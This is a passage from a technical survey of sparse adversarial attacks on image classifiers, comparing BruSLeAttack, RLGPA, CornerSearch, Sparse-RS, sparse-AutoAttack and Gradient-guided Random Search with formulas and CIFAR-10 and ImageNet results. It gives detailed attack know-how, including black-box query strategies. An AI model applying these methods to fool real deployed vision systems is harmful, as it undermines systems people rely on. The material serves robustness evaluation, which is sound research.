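A black-box attacker can estimate a pixel's influence by recording the results of earlier candidates that included it. BruSLeAttack, presented at ICLR 2024, does this using the model's scores. Zhou and colleagues describe it as a Bayesian sparsity search. A Bayesian method starts with an estimate and revises it as evidence arrives.

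Counting successes and failures is a simple way to do this. If n⁺ tests involving a pixel succeeded and n⁻ failed, its estimated chance of success is

(n⁺ + 1) / (n⁺ + n⁻ + 2).

An untested pixel starts with an estimate of 0.5. After three successes and one failure, the estimate is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 0.67. After a single failure, it is 0.33. The added constants prevent one result from moving the estimate to 0 or 1. This formula is an illustration. An attack with access to the model's scores can also use the size of each change in the margin.

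Unlike a saliency map, a query record contains measured effects on the target, but it starts empty and fills slowly. Even an attack that tests 50 pixels at a time would need about 1,004 queries to cover an ImageNet image once, and each query would measure only the combined effect of its 50 pixels.

#### RLGPA: learning which rule to apply

Zhou and colleagues' RLGPA uses even less information, because it has access only to the predicted label. It starts from an image that already fools the model and tries to restore the changed colour values in groups, with one query per group.

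RLGPA doesn't learn a score for each pixel with its neural network. The network chooses among seven actions, each of which combines a group size with one of three rules for ordering the restorations:

- Primary starts with the values that have changed least.
- Safe forms random groups and starts with those that have changed most on average.
- Memory starts with the groups that have the best record in earlier tests.

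Memory uses the counting formula above and counts a restoration as a success if the model stays fooled. A successful restoration removes the value from the search, so every value still in the support has n⁺ = 0 and a score of 1/(n⁻ + 2). Memory therefore tries the values with the fewest failures first.

Groups get smaller as fewer colour values remain changed. If 3,072 values are still changed, a group contains 4, 7 or 13 of them, depending on the action. With 500 left, it contains one or two. After at most 32 tests, the attack forms new groups and the network chooses an action again, based on the attack's recent progress and remaining queries. When Zhou and colleagues kept the original groups instead of regrouping, the median number of changed values rose from 24.5 to 128.

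The table compares RLGPA with SparseEvo, an older attack that also uses only the model's predicted labels, on an undefended CIFAR-10 model. It shows the median share of colour values that each attack had changed.

| Goal | Queries | RLGPA | SparseEvo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | 500 | 0.26% | 2.15% |
| A chosen wrong class | 1,000 | 8.69% | 2.10% |
| A chosen wrong class | 2,000 | 0.85% | 1.81% |

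In targeted attacks with 2,000 queries, RLGPA changed a median of about 26 values, compared with 56 for SparseEvo. With 1,000 queries, it did much worse than SparseEvo. In targeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50, the medians after 20,000 queries were 0.34% for RLGPA and 0.70% for SparseEvo.

The learned choice of rules contributed less than these results might suggest. Using Memory alone with a fixed relative group size changed a median of 25.5 values, not significantly different from the full attack's 24.5. Choosing actions at random was significantly worse. The network had mostly learned to avoid bad rules, and it would have been of little use to an attacker who already knew that Memory worked well.

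This learning also depends on experience with other images. When Zhou and colleagues reset the network before each image, the median rose to 122.5. In a separate test, they trained it on 40 images and then froze it, which reduced the median on 20 new images from 165 to 23. The training took up to 80,000 queries (2,000 per image), which are not counted in the budget for each new image. A saliency map from a surrogate requires no such training on the target.

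## Random search guided by the ranking

An attack can use a ranking to choose which pixels to try more often, and use the measured loss to choose which changes to keep. A wrong ranking then leads to extra attempts, but the attack still rejects any change that raises the loss. Researchers reached this design in stages. An attack from 2019 drew sets of pixels from a ranked list, its successor searched at random without a ranking, and a recent attack adds gradients to that random search.

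### CornerSearch: drawing sets from a measured ranking

In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2019) ranked pixels without gradients. Their attack, CornerSearch, sets each pixel in turn to each of the eight extreme colours and records how the model's scores change. It then sorts these one-pixel changes separately for each wrong class, and once more for the margin.

It then combines changes from near the top of each list. To choose a change, it draws from the first N entries, where the entry at position i has probability

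P(i) = (2N − 2i + 1) / N².

With N = 100, the first entry has a 1.99% chance of being drawn and the last has a 0.01% chance, and the top half of the list gets 75% of the draws. The attack starts with sets of two changes and tests 1,000 sets from each list. If none of them fools the model, it tries sets of three, and so on up to sets of 50.

Croce and Hein considered repeating the sweep after each change, as a greedy attack would. They rejected this because it takes too many queries and a poor early choice would affect every later step. With independent draws, a poor choice doesn't affect later ones, and the attack can evaluate the draws in large batches.

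On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, CornerSearch changed a median of 2 pixels, compared with 12 for SparseFool and 47 for JSMA. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the medians were 50 pixels for CornerSearch and 101 for SparseFool. However, CornerSearch took about 55 times as long and failed on 7% of the images, while SparseFool succeeded on all of them.

Independent draws are a weakness because the attack doesn't use the results of one draw to improve the next. Even if a set of 20 pixels almost fools the model, the next draw starts from the same ranking. The ranking is also based on the unmodified image, even when the attack changes many pixels together. Zhong and Liu later compared CornerSearch with random search on eight CIFAR-10 models trained against size-bounded changes. With 20 pixels, CornerSearch left 26.7% to 43.8% of images correctly classified, while random search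 left 6.1% to 18.8%.

### Sparse-RS: random swaps that the loss must approve

Croce and Hein built that random search, Sparse-RS, with three colleagues. It drops the ranking and keeps what it has already achieved:

1. Choose k random pixels and give each a random extreme colour.
2. Restore q randomly chosen pixels from the support, and replace them with q random pixels from outside it, again in random extreme colours.
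3. Submit the new image. Keep it if the loss is lower, and otherwise return to the previous one.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the model makes a mistake or the queries run out.

Each attempt takes one query. Pixels that stay in the support keep their colours, so the search must remove a well-placed pixel with a bad colour and add it back before the colour can change.

The number of swapped pixels, q, shrinks during the run. With a budget of 50 pixels and 10,000 queries, the ImageNet version swaps seven or eight pixels at a time at first, four after 50 queries and one by query 4,000. Croce and colleagues compare this with reducing the step size in gradient descent. Large swaps lower the loss quickly at first, and smaller ones later can improve a nearly finished solution without undoing most of it.

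#### Good pixels are easier to find than the best ones

Croce and colleagues worked out how long the search takes on a linear model in which each pixel can only switch between two values. If an image has d pixels and the attack swaps one at a time, the expected number of queries before all k pixels in the support belong to the best m is at most

k(d − k) × Σ_{i=0}^{k−1} 1 / ((k − i)(m − i)).

As in the earlier example with 50 helpful pixels, the total adds up the expected waiting times for each successful swap.

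For an image with 50,176 pixels and a budget of 50, random search takes about 2,300 queries to fill the support with pixels from the best 5,000, and about 4.1 million to find exactly the best 50. In a linear model, measuring every pixel once would identify the best 50 in 50,176 queries. Random search is therefore efficient only when many different sets of pixels would fool the model.

That condition seems to hold even for some difficult attacks. Croce and colleagues tried to make two undefended ImageNet models predict a randomly chosen wrong class by changing 150 pixels. With 100,000 queries, Sparse-RS succeeded on 98.2% of images for VGG and 95.6% for ResNet-50. CornerSearch used 450,000 queries and succeeded on 3.0% and 2.0%, though it was tested on only 100 images.

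### Why sparse-AutoAttack needs three attacks

Gradients can help an attack or mislead it, so Zhong and Liu's sparse-AutoAttack uses both sPGD, which follows them, and random search, which ignores them. It runs the unprojected version of sPGD, then the projected version, then Sparse-RS, for up to 10,000 iterations each. Once one attack fools the model on an image, the later attacks skip that image.

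An image that survives all three attacks requires 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 units of computation, where one unit is 10,000 forward passes. The ensemble finds adversarial examples that the best single attack misses. On a robust ResNet-18, Zhong and Liu measured a robust accuracy of 5.8% under the better version of sPGD, 10.5% under Sparse-RS and 4.9% under the ensemble.

### How Gradient-guided Random Search works

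*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* combines the two approaches in one attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). It starts like Sparse-RS, with k random pixels in random colours. Each step then works as follows:

1. Use the gradient at the current image to compute an add score for every pixel outside the support and a drop score for every pixel inside it.
2. Rescale each group of scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Call the rescaled score z.
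3. Draw q pixels to add, with probabilities proportional to exp(z/4).
4. Draw q pixels to restore, with probabilities proportional to exp(−z), so pixels with low drop scores leave most often.
5. Set each colour channel of the new pixels to 0 or 1, whichever the sign of its slope favours.
6. Keep the new image if its margin is lower. Otherwise return to the previous image, and don't propose any of the same pixels again until the attack accepts a change.

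The number of swapped pixels starts at 80% of the budget and halves at fixed points in the run. With a budget of 20 pixels, the attack first swaps 16 at a time and eventually swaps one. GRS computes each candidate's gradient along with its margin, so every step takes a forward and a backward pass, which is three times the computation of a Sparse-RS query. The gradients of rejected candidates are not used.

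#### Temperature

The temperature, T, which divides z, controls how closely the draws follow the ranking. The table shows how much more likely the attack is to draw a given pixel than one with an average score.

| Rescaled score z | T = 4 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 12 | 22,026 |

A very high temperature makes all pixels almost equally likely to be chosen, as in Sparse-RS. A temperature close to zero makes the attack choose the top-ranked pixel every time.

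GRS uses a temperature of 4 for adding pixels and 1 for dropping them because the drop score was usually more reliable than the add score on ImageNet. On the four robust ImageNet models, restoring a pixel drawn at temperature 1 lost 35% to 37% less of the attack's progress than restoring a random pixel. At temperature 4, it lost only 13% to 14% less.

#### Colours

The sign of a slope is easier to get right than the order of thousands of pixels. In each channel, the predicted effects of the two extreme values differ by |g_c|, the size of the slope, so the better value beats a random choice between them by half of |g_c| on average. Over the whole pixel, the predicted advantage of the recommended colour is half the sum of the slope sizes.

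Each prediction can be wrong by up to λC/2, where λ limits how quickly the pixel's slopes change and C is the number of channels. The true advantage over a random extreme colour is therefore at least

½ Σ_c |g_c| − λC.

The pixel with slopes of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1 has a predicted advantage of 0.5. If λ is 0.1, the recommended colour beats a random one by at least 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 on average. If λ is 0.2, the bound no longer guarantees that the recommended colour is better than a random one.

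In tests with randomly placed pixels, the attack accepted the recommended colour 1.3 to 3.0 times as often as a random colour on nine robust CIFAR-10 models. On ImageNet the ratio was only 1.06 to 1.22. On sAT and sTRADES, the two models trained against sPGD, the ratio was 0.84 to 0.90, so the recommendation was slightly harmful.

#### The no-repeat rule

A rejected change leaves the image and its gradient as they were, so both rankings stay the same. Until it accepts a change, GRS excludes every pixel it has already proposed to add or drop, because it would otherwise keep drawing the pixels with extreme scores. Optimisation researchers call this a tabu list.

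The exclusion ends sooner if fewer than q pixels remain available to drop or to add, because GRS then clears the whole list. With a budget of 20 and one swap at a time, the attack runs out of pixels to drop after 20 rejections, and the pixels it tried to add also become available again. The rule therefore spreads out the attempts but doesn't guarantee that the attack reaches the bottom of the ranking.

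### What a wrong ranking costs

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* distinguishes how a misleading gradient affects an attack that accepts every change from how it affects one where the gradient only influences which changes are tried.

#### Accepting every change

In the earlier example, 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful, and a set of 20 must contain 10 of them for the attack to succeed. A set chosen without useful information almost never does. A blind search that accepts every change therefore succeeds, on average, at most about once in 7 × 10⁷ steps, while one that keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps.

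The gap is so large because a search that accepts every swap loses the helpful pixels it finds. Suppose five of its 20 pixels are helpful. A random swap raises that number with a probability of 15/20 × 45/1004, or 3.4%, and lowers it with a probability of 5/20 × 959/1004, or 24%. The greedy search rejects the harmful swaps and keeps the helpful ones. The example is extreme because sPGD's gradients are informative on most models.

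#### Following the ranking loosely

GRS uses the ranking to choose which moves to try and keeps only those that improve the image. Compared with a uniform draw, it multiplies the probability of trying each move by e^(z/T)/Z, where Z is the average of e^(z/T) over all moves. Its chance of finding an improvement is therefore multiplied by the average of this factor over the moves that would improve the image.

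Let μ be the mean rescaled score of those improving moves. The exponential function is convex, so the average of e^(z/T) over them is at least e^(μ/T). Therefore

(acceptance rate with the ranking) / (acceptance rate without it) ≥ e^(μ/T) / Z.

If the scores follow a normal distribution, Z equals e^(1/(2T²)). The table shows the resulting lower limits on the ratio.

| Mean score of improving moves, μ | T = 4 | T = 1 |
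|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (informative) | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 0 (uninformative) | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| −0.5 (misleading) | 0.86 | 0.37 |

At T = 4, an uninformative ranking reduces the acceptance rate by at most 3%, and the misleading ranking reduces it by at most 14%. If the attack used the misleading ranking to add pixels in the example above, the expected number of steps would rise from 300 to at most about 350.

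A misleading ranking slows the search more when the scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose 120 of 50,126 pixels share one high score and the rest share one low score. The rescaled high score is about 20. At T = 4, the high-scoring pixels receive 29% of the draws. At T = 1, the attack draws a pixel outside the 120 only about once in two million draws. If none of the 120 pixels helps, the search slows moderately at T = 4 and practically stops at T = 1.

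The ImageNet measurements look similar. On the three robust convolutional models, the top 1% of pixels received 18% to 24% of the draws at T = 4, compared with 3% to 5% on CIFAR-10. After about 1,000 steps, ranked proposals on those models succeeded 20% to 55% less often than uniform ones with the same colour rule. That test used T = 4 for both adding and dropping, without the no-repeat rule.

### GRS against the ensemble

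*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared GRS with the sparse-AutoAttack ensemble in 18 settings: 13 combinations of model and budget on CIFAR-10, and five ImageNet models with a budget of 50 pixels. Each attack ran for up to 10,000 steps. In 17 settings, GRS matched or beat the best single attack in the ensemble, and it either beat the full ensemble or came within one percentage point of it. The table shows robust accuracy for seven of the settings.

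| Model | Pixel budget | Better sPGD | Sparse-RS | Ensemble | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, robust WideResNet | 20 | 9.1% | 6.5% | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, robust ResNet-18 | 20 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | 20 | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |
| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
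| ImageNet, robust transformer | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

GRS was significantly stronger than the ensemble in eight settings and significantly weaker in one, with no significant difference in nine. The significance test uses only images on which one attack fooled the model and the other didn't. Across all the CIFAR-10 settings, GRS alone fooled the model in 455 cases and the ensemble alone in 263.

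Each attack finds examples that the other misses, so it is useful to run both. On the ImageNet transformer, the two together reduced robust accuracy to 23.4%, three percentage points lower than with GRS alone.

GRS also beat most other gradient-based attacks by a wide margin. The closest was σ-zero, which minimises the number of changed values instead of working within a fixed budget. It matched GRS on two ImageNet models and was 1.5 to 10.8 points weaker on the other three.

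#### Cost

GRS takes at most three units per image, compared with up to seven for the ensemble. The actual difference depends on the model, because few images reach the ensemble's last attack when a model is easy to fool, while on sAT about three quarters survive both versions of sPGD.

On one graphics processor, GRS took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The three attacks in the ensemble took 527 to 699 seconds when each ran on every image, or 3.7 to 5.0 times as long. Sparse-RS took more than half of the ensemble's time in two of the three timings, even though each of its steps needs only a third of the computation of a GRS step. Part of the gap is therefore due to the official Sparse-RS code being slow.

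The comparison with the ensemble is fairer when both methods use the same amount of computation. GRS₀, an earlier version of GRS, ran for 23,000 steps on CIFAR-10, which takes 6.9 units. It was significantly stronger than the ensemble in eight of the 13 settings, about equal in four and weaker in one. Two separate runs of 10,000 steps did better than the single long run in nine settings, so a new random start often helped more than extra steps.

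#### Where GRS loses

GRS lost most clearly to the ensemble on the robust ResNet-18, where GRS left 6.4% of images correctly classified and the ensemble left 4.7%. The 23,000-step run reduced GRS's figure to 5.6%, which was still significantly worse than the ensemble's. GRS was also weaker on the undefended ImageNet ResNet-50 with 100 pixels, leaving 0.9% correctly classified compared with the ensemble's 0.3%. With 50 pixels on that model, it was significantly weaker in one of three runs with different random seeds.

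On both models, sPGD was stronger than random search, so following the gradient closely may work better there than following it loosely. This cannot be the whole explanation, because sPGD also beat random search on the ImageNet transformer, where GRS outperformed both.

### Which parts of GRS matter

The same study removed parts of the attack one at a time. It tested some changes on GRS and others on GRS₀, which uses a temperature of 4 for dropping, lacks the no-repeat rule and spends a quarter of its steps adjusting colours. The two versions are equally strong on CIFAR-10. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to robust accuracy, so a higher number means the part was more important to the attack.

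| Change | Tested on | CIFAR-10, 5 settings | ImageNet, 5 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every candidate | GRS | 11.5 to 29.2 | 9.1 to 24.0 |
| Allow repeat proposals | GRS | −0.3 to 4.0 | −0.1 to 2.0 |
| Use random extreme colours | GRS₀ | 0.9 to 2.5 | Not tested |
| Choose pixels uniformly | GRS₀ | 0.5 to 1.3 | Not tested |

Checking the loss mattered far more than anything the gradient contributed. On sTRADES, a version that accepted every candidate left 87.2% of images correctly classified, making it a weaker attack than sPGD. Pixel ranking had the smallest effect on CIFAR-10 and was significant in only three of the five settings, while the colour rule was significant in all five.

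#### How warm the ranking should be

A separate comparison on ImageNet varied how the attack chooses pixels to add. It used 500 images and two robust ResNet-50 models. Every run had a budget of 50 pixels and a temperature of 1 for dropping pixels. The table shows robust accuracy.

| Choice of pixels to add | No-repeat rule | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | No | 8.8% | 8.2% |
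| Ranked, T = 4 | No | 10.0% | 9.2% |
| Uniform | Yes | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| Ranked, T = 4 | Yes | 7.4% | 7.8% |
| Ranked, T = 1 | Yes | 13.0% | 11.0% |

At T = 1 the attack was weaker than the official Sparse-RS, which left 11.0% and 10.8%, although single-step measurements had predicted that colder proposals would succeed more often on most models. A low temperature can make the next step likely to succeed but still confine the attack to the same few pixels for the rest of the run.

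At T = 4, the ranking helped only when combined with the no-repeat rule. Even then, it beat uniform choice by just 1.4 and 0.2 points (seven images and one image).

These 500 images were also used to choose the final settings from nine variants, which tends to overstate the chosen variant's performance. On separate images, GRS still kept most of its lead over GRS₀. It was 2.3 and 2.8 points stronger on the same two models and 0.9 to 1.6 points stronger on three others.

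### An unexplained gain on sTRADES

On sTRADES, GRS beat Sparse-RS by 3.4 points, although gradients seemed unlikely to help there. In the measurements, high-ranked pixels tended to be worse than low-ranked ones, and the recommended colour was no better than a random guess. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* does not explain why GRS still did better.

The no-repeat rule doesn't seem to explain this result, because GRS₀ reached the same 58.0% without it. GRS did 4.0 points worse on this model when the rule was removed, probably because of its low temperature for dropping. The drop score is misleading on sTRADES, so without the rule GRS would keep trying to remove the same useful pixels.

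That leaves the gradient-based choices of pixel and colour, which improved GRS₀ by 1.1 and 2.3 points on sTRADES. The measurements stopped before step 1,000 of 10,000 and mostly tested one pixel at a time. The gradient might become more useful later in the run, or when the attack swaps several pixels at once, but the published experiments didn't test either possibility.

### Access to gradients and independent checks

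GRS needs the target's gradients, so it cannot replace Sparse-RS when an attacker can only submit images. A black-box attacker could try using a surrogate to generate the proposals and the target's scores to decide which to accept, as GreedyPixel does. The published experiments don't include this variant.

The colour rule would also be weak against a defence that removes the gradient. The rounding defence described earlier makes every slope zero. The published algorithm sets a channel to 0 whenever its slope isn't negative, so every pixel it added would be black. Sparse-RS would still try all eight extreme colours, which is a reason to keep it in an evaluation.

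All the results for GRS come from the paper that introduced it, which includes a promise to release the code and the outcome for every image. The figures for the older attacks have more support because Zhong and Liu measured similar values on sAT. GRS often beats the ensemble by only one to three points, so this advantage needs the same kind of independent check.
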